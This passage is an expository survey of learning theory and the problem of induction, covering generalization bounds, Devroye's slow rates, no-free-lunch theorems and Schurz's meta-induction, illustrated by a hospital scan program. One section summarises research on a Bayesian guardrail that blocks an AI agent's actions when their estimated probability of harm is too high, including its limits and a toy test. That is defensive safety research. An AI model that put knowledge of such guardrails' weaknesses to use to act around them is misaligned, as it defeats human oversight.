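Large networks usually have a finite VC dimension, but it is far larger than the number of training cases, so this bound is vacuous for them too. Calculating a tighter bound for the whole family of networks would not help much. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, and the networks reached zero training error, even though such a network can do no better than chance on new images. A useful bound for a network trained on real labels therefore has to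 depend on something that distinguishes it from one that has memorized noise.

### What bounds for large networks achieve

One such property is how briefly someone can describe the finished network. Before seeing the data, the developers fix a code that assigns a string of bits to every rule, with no string being the beginning of another. They then divide up the 5% chance of failure unequally, giving a rule with a C-bit string the share 2^(−C). These shares add up to at most the whole 5%, and the argument for a thousand rules now gives

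e ≤ ê + √( [ C ln 2 + ln 20 ] / 2n ).

With 50,000 cases, a rule with a 1,000-bit description has a margin of 8.3 points, however many other rules the code covers. A network that takes 32 million bits to describe again has a margin of 1,490 points. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a network whose weights are drawn at random. The margin then depends on how far training has moved the distribution of the weights from the developers' starting distribution.

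In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Researchers have since obtained bounds for large language models. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that these bounds apply to compressed models, such as a version of LLaMA2 with two bits per parameter, and may not hold for the originals.

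Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter language model after further training. The original model stays fixed, so the code only has to describe the changes. They trained a "teacher" copy by rewarding correct answers, then trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each number to one of five values. On average, the student's changes took up about 15,000 times less space than the teacher's. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and well above the original model's.

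That is a strong result, but it took between 440,000 and 2.5 million training tasks, and the student kept only 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Nobody has shown that the compression works for much larger models. The theorem also requires the original model not to depend on the sampled tasks. This is hard to confirm for public maths problems, which may well have been in its training data.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the network unmodified and use a simpler surrogate whose error rate has a good bound. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree. If the surrogate's error rate is at most 20% and the two disagree on at most 15% of cases, the network's error rate is at most 35%. Measuring the disagreement requires no labels. The table gives their results for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten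 classes and has a test error of 5.84%. For comparison, the last row uses Hoeffding's inequality.

| Method | Upper bound on the error rate (99% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Size of the network's weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition of the possible images | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a short description | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, with its errors counted on other images | 17.4% |
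| 584 errors counted on 10,000 test images | 7.4% |

Guessing gives an error rate of 90%, so the partition bound is nearly worthless. The surrogate bounds are much better, but the surrogates are less accurate than the network. The network is right in many of the cases where they disagree, and the bound still counts these cases against it. The best surrogate bound is in effect a test, and an ordinary test of the network does better.

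For language models, the gap between a bound and measured performance can be very large. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures in bits how well a model predicts text. A score of b bits is as good as guessing among 2^b equally likely words or word fragments. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, scores 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 165. The bound guarantees a score no worse than 14.84 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 29,000. Blind guessing from the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 would score 15.62 bits. With a smaller calibration sample, the bound is worse than blind guessing.

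All these bounds assume that the new cases come from the same population as the training cases. The new hospital has plenty of unlabelled scans, so it could measure how often the program and a surrogate disagree there, but the bound on the surrogate's errors would still apply only to the test hospital. Zhu and colleagues consider what happens if somebody supplies labelled cases from the new population. The penalty for description length then disappears and only Hoeffding's margin remains, so this is again a test of a fixed predictor.

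### Consistent methods and slow convergence

The bounds so far compare a program with the best rule in some family. A more ambitious goal is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve in the population. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that some methods, called universally consistent, reach this rate in the limit whatever the population is. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, classifies a new scan by a majority vote among the k labelled scans most similar to it. If k grows without limit as the number n of labelled scans grows, while k/n shrinks to zero, the error rate converges to the lowest achievable, because the vote includes more and more neighbours that are also increasingly similar to the new scan.

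Stone's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in 1982 Luc Devroye proved that no rate can hold for every population. For example, suppose a population has a million equally common kinds of patient, and a separate coin toss for each kind decides whether all its members are ill or all are healthy. A list of the tosses would be a perfect rule, so the lowest achievable error rate is zero. But a method trained on 1,000 patients has data on at most 1,000 kinds. On the others it is right half the time, averaged over all the ways the coins could have landed, so its average error rate is at least 49.95%. For at least one set of tosses, its error rate must be at least as high as that average. With enough kinds of patient, this lower bound gets as close to 50% as one likes, for any method and any sample size.

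This argument uses a different population for each sample size, but Devroye's slow-rate theorem uses one population for all of them. For every learning method and every sequence of positive numbers that starts at 1/16 or below, never rises, and converges to zero, there is a population in which a perfect rule exists but the method's expected error rate never falls below the sequence. Some kinds of patient in this population are common and others rare, in proportions that make the share of patients whose kind has not yet appeared fall as slowly as one likes. The sequence could stay at 1/16 for the first trillion scans, so even a universally consistent method could still have an expected error rate of at least 1/16, or about 6%, at that point.

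Nobody expects hospital patients to be like this. Similar scans usually have similar diagnoses, and anyone who can quantify that similarity can often derive a rate. But the rate then depends on that assumption about patients, which someone has to defend.

### Estimating the lowest achievable error

Suppose the scan program is wrong on 5% of scans. Those scans may be too blurred for anyone to read, or the program may be missing something. Determining which requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error rate, and no method can estimate that rate well in every population.

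Suppose two populations each contain a billion equally common kinds of patient. In the first, one fair coin toss per kind determines the diagnosis for every patient of that kind, so the lowest achievable error rate is zero. In the second, a separate toss determines each patient's diagnosis, so no rule can have an error rate below 50%. Two patients of the same kind could help distinguish the populations, but only about one in 2,000 samples of 1,000 patients contains such a pair. Any sample without one is equally probable in both populations. Given such a sample, an estimate of 25% for the lowest achievable error rate is off by 25 percentage points in either population, and any other estimate is off by at least that much on average across the two.

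Developers can still measure the error rate of a finished program despite these results. Hoeffding's inequality holds however a population is structured, so a test on fresh labelled cases works even in the strange populations above. The measurement also gives an upper limit on the lowest achievable error rate, since the best rule is at least as good as this program. For a useful lower limit, the developers need further assumptions, such as one about how much doctors can see on a blurred scan.

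### Convergence without a signal

Philosophers have studied a similar guarantee without probabilities. Formal learning theory began with papers by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in 1967, and Kevin Kelly and others later developed it into a theory of scientific method. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist examines ravens one by one to find out whether all of them are black. An ornithologist using a bold method answers "yes" until a non-black raven appears and "no" from then on, and eventually settles on the right answer whatever ravens turn up. An ornithologist using a sceptical method gives no answer until the evidence proves one, and so never answers if all ravens are black.

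The bold ornithologist may have the right answer from the first raven, but she can never be certain of it. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes statistical consistency as the probabilistic version of this kind of convergence to the truth, and a consistent method also gives no signal when it has got there.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that convergence in the limit permits any behaviour in the short run. A consistent method may, for example, do no better than coin tosses on its first million scans. Every finite record of successes or failures is therefore compatible with convergence, so a guarantee of convergence does not limit how often a program will err during the ten years a hospital uses it.

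The usual defence of the requirement is that it still rules out some methods. The sceptical method fails it, and so does a rule that always predicts that emeralds will switch from green to blue just after the ones examined so far. Even if all emeralds are green, that rule never predicts it. Ruling these methods out is a real achievement, since the argument does not assume that nature is uniform. But the requirement would seldom eliminate any of the programs a hospital is choosing between.

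Learning theorists have a stronger reply, which also requires as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose that emeralds are either all green or green up to some point and blue from then on. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears changes their mind at most once. Someone who predicts after the first green emerald that the fourth will be blue may have to switch to "all green" when the fourth is green, and switch again when a later one is blue. Under this added requirement, the only conjecture allowed after a run of green emeralds is that all are green, though one may also withhold judgement. Results of this kind depend on which sequences of observations are assumed to be possible, and under different assumptions the same reasoning can favour predicting blue.

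The theorems also require evidence that can conclusively refute some of the hypotheses. A finite record of a program's errors can't rule out any error rate strictly between 0 and 1, because a program with any such rate could have produced it. In the statistical version, theorists study how the chance of reaching the right answer changes with more data. That chance can fall, as in the encyclopedia's hypothetical vaccine trial, where a method has a 90% chance of recognizing an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Common statistical methods are liable to such reversals, though in many problems some methods keep them small.

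Some questions about a predictor cannot be answered reliably even in the limit. One is whether a program's errors will eventually stop, even if an observer sees every answer and every label. An opponent could make the program err whenever the observer thinks the errors will stop, and answer correctly whenever the observer thinks they will go on forever. The observer then either settles on a wrong opinion or never settles. The question can be answered only under an assumption that excludes such sequences, for example that the cases are i.i.d.

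### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply convergence to AI safety. They consider a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the action is too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it that the guardrail can calculate.

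The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates these by Bayes' theorem as observations arrive. For each proposed action, it finds the theory with the highest product of two numbers: the theory's current probability and the probability of harm according to that theory. Call this the cautious theory C, and call the true theory T. By the choice of C,

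prob(C) × harm(C) ≥ prob(T) × harm(T).

Once T is the most probable theory, replacing prob(C) with prob(T) on the left cannot make that side smaller. Dividing both sides by prob(T) then gives harm(C) ≥ harm(T), so the cautious theory's figure is an upper bound on harm(T).

If the observations are i.i.d., the theories all differ, and the true theory T has a positive prior probability, then T becomes the most probable theory after some number of observations N and stays so. The theorem gives no value for N, so the operators of a guardrail that relies on it could not tell whether the guardrail was already safe or would need, say, a billion more observations.

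Another theorem in the paper does not need i.i.d. data and holds from the first observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior was 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 1 in 20,000. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still probable enough to be the true one and use the one that predicts the most danger. This requires knowing a lower limit for the true theory's prior, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

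Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. It amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the probabilities swing infinitely often between near-certainty of one theory and near-certainty of the other.

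They also tested guardrails in a simple game where an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. When the guardrail kept even very improbable theories, it blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When it kept only the leading theories, the agent often died early. With settings in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail with no such guarantee, which averaged the probability of harm over all theories.

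Bengio and colleagues also discuss a problem seen in the hospital example. A theory about when harm happens and a theory about when somebody records harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are right. Another open problem they list is that a learned predictor would have to estimate the bound, and it would make errors of its own. In 2025 Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

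### No free lunch

Devroye's populations are chosen to defeat a particular method, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, concern averages over all possible situations. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces them with an example. Every morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. If you always predict "tasty", your errors are as follows.

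| Share of wrong predictions | Histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | TTT |
| 1/3 | TTN, TNT, NTT |
| 2/3 | TNN, NTN, NNT |
| 1 | NNN |

Across the eight possible histories, each of the 128 possible methods makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. A method and a pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right, together determine a history. The method's first prediction and the word "right" determine the first day's outcome. That outcome determines the second prediction, which together with "wrong" determines the second day's outcome, and so on. Each of the eight patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history. If all histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error rate of one half.

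The same thing happens with classification. Suppose bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values, which gives eight kinds. Each kind tastes either good or bad, and you have tasted six of them. The remaining two could taste four different ways. Whatever you predict for them, you are completely right in one case, half right in two and completely wrong in one.

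Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Developers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means training each one on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. By Wolpert's reasoning, this has no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

The obvious objection is to treating all histories as equally probable. This amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decides whether each breakfast is tasty, so the past carries no information about the future, even though the assumption sounds neutral. Over 1,000 days, it puts the chance that fewer than 40% or more than 60% of breakfasts are tasty at less than one in 200 million. Someone who starts from this assumption is practically certain, before the first breakfast, that there is nothing to learn, which is why all methods do equally badly under it.

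Wolpert replied that users of a learning method have to show that the real distribution of situations suits their method, and that for every distribution favouring method A over method B there is another favouring B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this reply again assumes uniformity, now by treating all distributions alike. They see no reason to accept that learning problems come from any distribution at all, and they think Wolpert has to justify the uniform one. Their answer seems right insofar as the theorem gives a hospital no reason to expect its program to do as badly as a coin toss.

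Without the uniform distribution, the weaker conclusion still holds that every method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves several results of this kind about predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones. In the simplest, a method succeeds on a sequence if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on. There are countably many finite beginnings, and each has only one continuation that matches all the method's predictions, so the method succeeds on at most countably many sequences and fails on the uncountably many others. Putnam had already proved that for every computable learning machine there is another that learns everything the first one learns and something more. These results mean that a method's success always depends on the situation it is in, not that failure is probable in practice.

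### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this weaker conclusion but deny that it makes all learning methods equally unjustified. Their main point is that many standard methods take two inputs, data and a model. In empirical risk minimization, for example, the model is the family of rules from which the method chooses. The user's assumptions about the situation go into the model, and one can judge the method by how well it does with whatever model it is given.

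By this standard, some methods are demonstrably better than others. Empirical risk minimization keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. With N rules and n i.i.d. cases, its expected error rate is at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best rule, or 1.9 points for 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases. The opposite method, which keeps the rule with the most training errors, has an expected error rate within the same margin of the worst rule's. If 100 methods are trained on half of 10,000 cases and compared on the other half, the chosen rule's error rate is on average at most 2.1 points above that of the best of the 100 trained rules.

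This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, in which both methods do equally well. If every label is a coin toss, the best and worst rules in the family are both wrong about half the time, so getting close to the best brings no advantage. The choice of method matters only if some rules in the family predict better than others.

The justification is therefore conditional. Someone who has reason to think that the family contains a good rule, and that the cases are i.i.d., has reason to expect the method to find a nearly optimal one. The justification is weakest for the kind of program this report began with. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that in deep learning the model and the method are hard to separate. A large network can represent almost any rule, so choosing that family involves almost no assumption. The useful restriction seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to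 find simple solutions on the problems where deep learning works well. Nobody writes that restriction down, so it is hard to judge whether it suits a particular hospital.

### What justifies the model

If the method's justification depends on the model, the user needs a reason to believe in the model. The philosopher John Norton holds that such reasons always come from facts about the subject at hand. In his material theory of induction, no general rule makes an inference from samples good or bad. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share a melting point. The same inference about wax would be bad, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

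Norton rejects all general schemes for induction, including Bayesian ones, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend general methods that take local assumptions as input. On both views, someone who relies on a program needs facts about its subject matter. We learned such facts, for example that elements have fixed melting points, by inference from earlier observations, and that inference relied on other facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress. For machine learning, they expect it to lead quickly to assumptions that people did not reach by machine learning, and from there to the general problem of induction. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a single broad assumption that nature is uniform, because people can at least question local assumptions one at a time. A hospital has no way to investigate the uniformity of nature, but it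 can compare its scanners with those at the test hospital.

Spelda and Stritecky (2024), in *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?*, apply Norton's theory to neural networks. Many different rules fit the same training data, and they argue that a restriction on complexity narrows the choice and ties the risk of the inference to facts in the domain. Their main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large trained network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well by itself. They use this hypothesis to define a local kind of stability for cases where bounds over the whole family of networks are unavailable. They see this as one part of a justification, alongside arguments that a method is optimal among the available ones.

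This explains how a network with far too many parameters could still learn something simple, but what it learns may be simple and still wrong. The pneumonia detector that Kopanitsa described relied on features of the hospital, which can be simpler to recognize than pneumonia. To use Norton's approach, a hospital would have to know which facts its program's answers depend on. Tumours may look the same on scans from both hospitals, but this supports relying on the program only if its answers depend on the tumours.

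## Arguments for relying on the best method without proof that it is reliable

Everything doctors know about tumours and scanners comes from earlier observations. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies applying such observations to new cases. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. Every such inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot prove this assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, because anyone who treats past experience as a guide to the future has already made the assumption. A hospital that trusts a program because similar programs have worked before is using the same circular reasoning.

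Some philosophers accept that nobody can break this circle. They defend induction (reasoning from observed to unobserved cases) by arguing only that it does at least as well as any alternative, whether or not it does well. If a similar argument works for learned predictors, a hospital could have a reason to rely on a program without knowing its error rate.

### Reichenbach's argument

Hans Reichenbach made the best-known argument of this kind in 1938. Henderson quotes his comparison with a doctor who cannot promise that surgery will save a patient but knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation".

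Reichenbach thought that the aim of induction is to find the limits of frequencies. Suppose a program reads scans forever and we note its share of errors after each one. If the share settles down to one number, that number is the limit. Reichenbach's rule is to suppose that the limit equals the share observed so far. After 50 errors in 1,000 scans we suppose 5%, and we correct this figure as more scans come in. If there is a limit, the rule's figure eventually gets as close to it as we like and stays there, by the definition of a limit. If there is none, Reichenbach held, no method can succeed. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, gives the argument as a table, following Wesley Salmon.

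| | The world is uniform | The world is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| We use induction | Success | Failure |
| We use another method | Success or failure | Failure |

Induction does at least as well as its rivals whether or not nature is uniform, so we apparently lose nothing by using it. Reichenbach compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He doesn't know whether there are fish, but he should cast his net anyway. Marc Lange objected that this assumes casting the net has no downside. A hospital that relied on a bad program could send home ill patients whom a radiologist would have treated.

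### Oracles and rival rules

The bottom right cell of the table is wrong. Suppose a program gets one scan wrong, the next two right, the next four wrong, the next eight right, and so on. Its share of errors swings forever between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every error. Salmon's example was an oracle who could predict perfectly even where there is no pattern.

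The top row has a problem too, because infinitely many rules converge to the same limit. One of them adds 900/n to the observed share of errors after n scans, up to a maximum of 100%. After 50 errors in 1,000 scans, it gives an error rate of 95%, while Reichenbach's rule gives 5%. After a million scans the two estimates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and in the limit they agree. Reichenbach replied that his own rule is easier to handle and carries the smallest risk. The first reason is about convenience, and the second depends on what happens before the limit, which his argument doesn't address.

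Someone can know the limit and still predict the next case badly. Suppose healthy and ill patients alternate, starting with a healthy one. The share of ill patients converges to one half, and Reichenbach's rule finds this limit. But someone who always predicts whichever diagnosis has been more common so far, and "ill" when the two are tied, gets every patient wrong.

Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, notes that these arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers, but he thought they contained something worth developing. Reichenbach answered the oracle objection by saying that anyone using induction would notice the oracle's record of success and start to trust it. He never showed that such a person could predict as well as the oracle. Gerhard Schurz, in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction* (2021), finds three versions of the argument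 that Reichenbach did not distinguish, and turns the third into a theorem.

### Meta-induction

Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events, and calls this meta-induction. The theorems behind it come from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. A hospital that has m diagnostic programs and learns the correct diagnosis after each scan could proceed as follows.

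1. Each program gives a probability that the patient is ill.
2. The hospital takes a weighted average of these probabilities as its own forecast. For the first scan, all the weights are equal.
3. When the diagnosis arrives, the hospital scores each program. The loss is the distance between the program's probability and the truth, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and the success is one minus the loss. A program that gave an ill patient a 90% probability of being ill has a success of 0.9.
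4. The hospital adds up each program's successes so far. If the total is S after n scans, the program's new weight is exp(ηS), where η = √(8 ln(m)/(n + 1)).

If three programs have average successes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 over ten scans, they get about 68%, 28% and 5% of the total weight. After 100 scans with the same averages, the best program has 95% and the worst has almost none. If the programs then give probabilities of 90%, 30% and 50% for a patient, the combined forecast is 87%.

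Copying whichever program has the best record is simpler than taking a weighted average and often works well, but an adversary can exploit it. Suppose one spam filter lets every message through, another blocks every message, and a spammer can see which one you are copying. He sends spam when you copy the first and stops when you copy the second, so that only legitimate messages arrive. You are wrong every time, although one of the two filters must have been right at least half the time. A weighted average limits the damage because you never rely entirely on one filter.

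Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, give the bound that Schurz uses. After n rounds with m candidates,

success rate of the best candidate − success rate of the weighted forecast ≤ 1.78 × √(ln(m)/n).

The left-hand side is the regret, which is how much worse the forecast has done than the best candidate. With ten candidates, the regret is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and at most 0.0085 after 100,000. This bound goes to zero as n grows, and unlike the convergence theorems in the previous section, it applies at every n.

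The proof is simplest with a different loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that a program gave to the correct diagnosis. Ten programs start with equal weights, and after each scan each program's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. The probability that the weighted forecast gave to the whole sequence of correct diagnoses is then exactly the average of the ten programs' probabilities for that sequence, so it is at least a tenth of the highest. Taking logarithms, the forecast's total loss is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, above the best program's, however many scans there are. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that this is ordinary Bayesian updating with equal priors.

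### The conditions of the bound

This proof does not require the scans to be i.i.d. or exchangeable. The bound holds even if the population shifts or an opponent chooses the cases, so in this respect it is stronger than anything in the earlier sections.

The guarantee does not protect a hospital from every effect of a shift, though, because it compares the forecast with the best single program over the whole period. Suppose program A is wrong on 5% of the first 10,000 scans and program B on 20%, and then a new scanner swaps their error rates. B's record catches up with A's only at about scan 20,000, so the weighted forecast follows A for nearly all of the second 10,000 scans and is wrong on about 20% of them. Over the whole period, the forecast and both programs are each wrong about 12.5% of the time, so the forecast has no regret. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published methods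 with bounds on their errors relative to the best sequence of switches between candidates, but these bounds get worse with every extra switch.

The loss also has to lie between 0 and 1 and be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the losses. Distance and squared distance both meet these conditions. Yes-or-no answers are a problem because their average is not generally a yes or no. One solution is to answer at random, so that a forecast of 87% becomes "ill" with a probability of 87%. The bound then applies to the expected error rate, provided that the true answer doesn't depend on the random choice. A hospital probably won't want to diagnose patients at random. It could instead call everyone with a forecast above 50% ill, but each mistake then has a loss of at least one half, so the guaranteed limit on the error rate doubles.

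The set of candidates must be finite, and its size matters. If it contains a perfect candidate for every possible sequence of n diagnoses, then m is 2 to the power n and the bound is about 1.48 for every n, which guarantees nothing. New candidates are also a problem, because vendors keep updating their programs and an updated program has no record yet. Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument needs a form of optimality that still holds as the pool of candidates grows.

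Finally, the hospital needs access to every candidate's forecasts and a diagnosis after each round.

### The best of a bad lot

The bound only compares the forecast with the best candidate, like the guarantee for a thousand rules in the previous section. The table gives the guaranteed limit on the expected error rate when a hospital combines ten yes-or-no programs and answers at random as described above.

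| Error rate of the best program | Limit after 1,000 scans | Limit after 100,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 48.5% | 40.9% |

If the best program is wrong on 40% of scans, the theorem guarantees only that the hospital will be wrong on at most about 40%. The forecast can do better than every program if the programs tend to make different mistakes, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Schurz (2020) acknowledges in *Meta-Induction* that induction may be the "best of a bad lot" in a world hostile to induction.

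The result also depends on how the hospital scores mistakes. At the new hospital, where one patient in a hundred is ill, the scan program's error rate is about 2.1%, while a useless rule that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1%. If both are candidates and every mistake counts the same, meta-induction will come to favour the useless rule. If instead a missed illness has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.05, the scan program's average loss is about 0.0018 and the useless rule's is 0.01. With only these two candidates, it takes about 33,000 diagnoses before the bound guarantees that the forecast will beat the useless rule.

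This problem is much worse when errors are rare. With ten candidates, the hospital would need about 73 billion scans to guarantee a difference of at most one in 100,000.

### From meta-induction back to induction

To answer Hume, Schurz adds a second step. He argues that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than non-inductive ones such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction favours them. Since we can justify meta-induction by mathematics alone, we are justified in using ordinary induction as well. The argument is not circular because the theorem makes no assumption about the future.

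Sterkenburg thinks this may be as close to a justification of induction as anyone can get, but with qualifications. Meta-induction can give science more weight than any rival without following its predictions. If science has ten times the weight of each of 100 rivals, the rivals together still have 91% of the weight, so the forecast will be close to theirs if they agree with one another. The argument therefore justifies following science only if science has been so much more successful that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, it justifies following science only for now, because a rival could begin to predict better tomorrow, and meta-induction would eventually switch to it.

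Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes this step more directly, arguing that it depends on an approximation condition that Schurz cannot defend. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a much weaker condition is enough.

Bakshi grants the theorem but raises two problems for the second step. The first, which he calls the identification problem, is that we have to say which methods count as inductive before we can check induction's record. Induction predicts sunrises well and share prices badly. If we count only the areas where it works, we still haven't said how to recognise it among the other methods.

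Schurz and Paul Thorn answer with Norton's material theory, on which local facts determine which inductions are good. Bakshi replies that meta-induction and Norton's theory disagree about particular cases. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory this was a good inference because a principle of crystallography supported it. According to Bakshi, meta-induction would not have favoured it, since it had no superior record at the time. Schurz could perhaps answer that the record belongs to the general method of inferring a crystal's form from those of related substances, which chemists had already used on other salts. Sterkenburg suggests instead treating induction as whatever scientists do and comparing that with horoscopes and similar methods. The problem hardly affects a hospital, because it can list its candidate programs by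 name.

The indetermination problem is harder to avoid. For any method with a good record, there are others with exactly the same record that will differ from it in future. Bakshi calls them Goodman methods, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a hospital's candidates are a good scan program and nine copies of it that will reverse their answers from tomorrow. All ten have the same record and therefore the same weight. If the good program gives tomorrow's first patient a 90% probability of being ill, the copies give 10%, and the combined forecast is 18%. The regret bound still holds. If the records cover 1,000 scans and the good program keeps giving 90% to the correct diagnosis, it will have half the total weight after about 20 more scans. But the first patient needs a forecast before then, and the records give no reason to prefer 90% to 18%.

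Schurz replies by leaving such methods out of the pool because they are more complex, meaning that the shortest computer program for each is longer. Bakshi objects that anyone who excludes them assumes that simple methods will predict better, which is the kind of inductive assumption Schurz wanted to avoid.

Schurz could make a milder reply, that the candidates don't have to start with equal weights. With the logarithmic loss, a candidate that starts with one millionth of the weight can have a total loss at most 13.8 lower than the forecast's, and one that starts with a tenth can have a total loss at most 2.3 lower. He could therefore admit the strange methods with tiny weights and still have a guarantee against all of them. This answers the charge that he rules them out in advance, but the starting weights would decide tomorrow's forecast, and they would still reflect a preference for simplicity.

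Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, proposes another way to deal with such rivals. In one example, a dumbbell has weighed three pounds every time, and a rival method predicts three pounds until 11 p.m. and nine pounds afterwards. Before 11 p.m., the second part of the rival has never affected a prediction, so Huegerich gives it no credit for the record. This is a sensible way to audit software, since a branch of code that has never run is untested. It gives us a reason to distrust the reversing copies, though it doesn't prove that the world will stay the same after 11 p.m.

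Huegerich also gives an argument like Reichenbach's for using the method with the best record. On this argument, if some method is reliable for a given kind of prediction, it must have succeeded so far, and if none is, we lose nothing by using the most successful one. Lange's objection applies here too, because a hospital that could have kept a radiologist can lose something by acting on a prediction instead.

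### A contract without reliability

Spelda and Stritecky describe the decision to use a program because of its low test error as a contract between people and the program. The contract depends on two inductive inferences. First, the program generalises from its training scans to the test scans, and people can check this by measuring its test error. Second, people infer that conditions at the new hospital will be like those in the test, an inference that no earlier test can check.

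Spelda and Stritecky argue that learning theory cannot justify the second inference, because it assumes that the new cases are i.i.d. or exchangeable with the test cases, which is already a claim about unobserved cases. Training on more varied data does not remove this problem. In invariant risk minimisation, developers use data from several environments, such as five hospitals, and try to keep only the features that have the same relation to the diagnosis in all of them. This may well produce a better program, but its users still have to assume that a sixth hospital differs from the five no more than they differ from one another.

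Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the contract can rest only on optimality. They say people should keep public records of how programs have performed and use meta-induction to choose among them. This would justify a choice as the best available without claiming that the program is reliable. They note that leaderboards, public rankings of programs by test accuracy, already work somewhat like this, and they want results from actual use included as well. Meta-induction becomes less useful as more results are kept private.

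This seems to be good advice for choosing between programs. It gives any one hospital a weaker reason to rely on the winner, because the bound is an average over all the cases in the record. Suppose 100 hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans and there are ten programs. The average regret is at most 0.85 points, but if the forecast matches the best program at 99 hospitals, it could be 85 points worse at the last one. Optimality is also relative to the listed candidates, so a hospital deciding whether to use any program at all has to include its own radiologists as a candidate and score their answers in the same way.

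### When no labels arrive

Spelda and Stritecky apply their argument to cases where nobody can check the answers, such as using machine learning to reconstruct images of distant objects in space from sparse radio data, or ancient climates from tree rings, corals and ice cores. They also consider opponents who keep changing the cases to make a program fail. They write that in these situations the contract comes to depend on what people can observe now, such as simulated images or a current model of the opponent, and that meta-induction remains optimal.

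The theorem still holds, but it applies only to scored rounds, and here there are none. If no diagnosis ever arrives, every program's total stays at zero and the weights stay equal. Because the loss is convex, the forecast still does at least as well as the programs do on average. But if one program is wrong on 5% of scans and nine are wrong on 40%, that average is 36.5%, and the hospital has no way to know which program should get more weight.

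The new hospital could use weights from the test hospital, but the bound would then cover only the test hospital's scans. If the program with the most weight is the worst at the new hospital, the weights will never change. Setting the weights with simulated scans has the same drawback, since the bound would cover only the simulations. In either case, the hospital has to assume that success in one place carries over to another, which meta-induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

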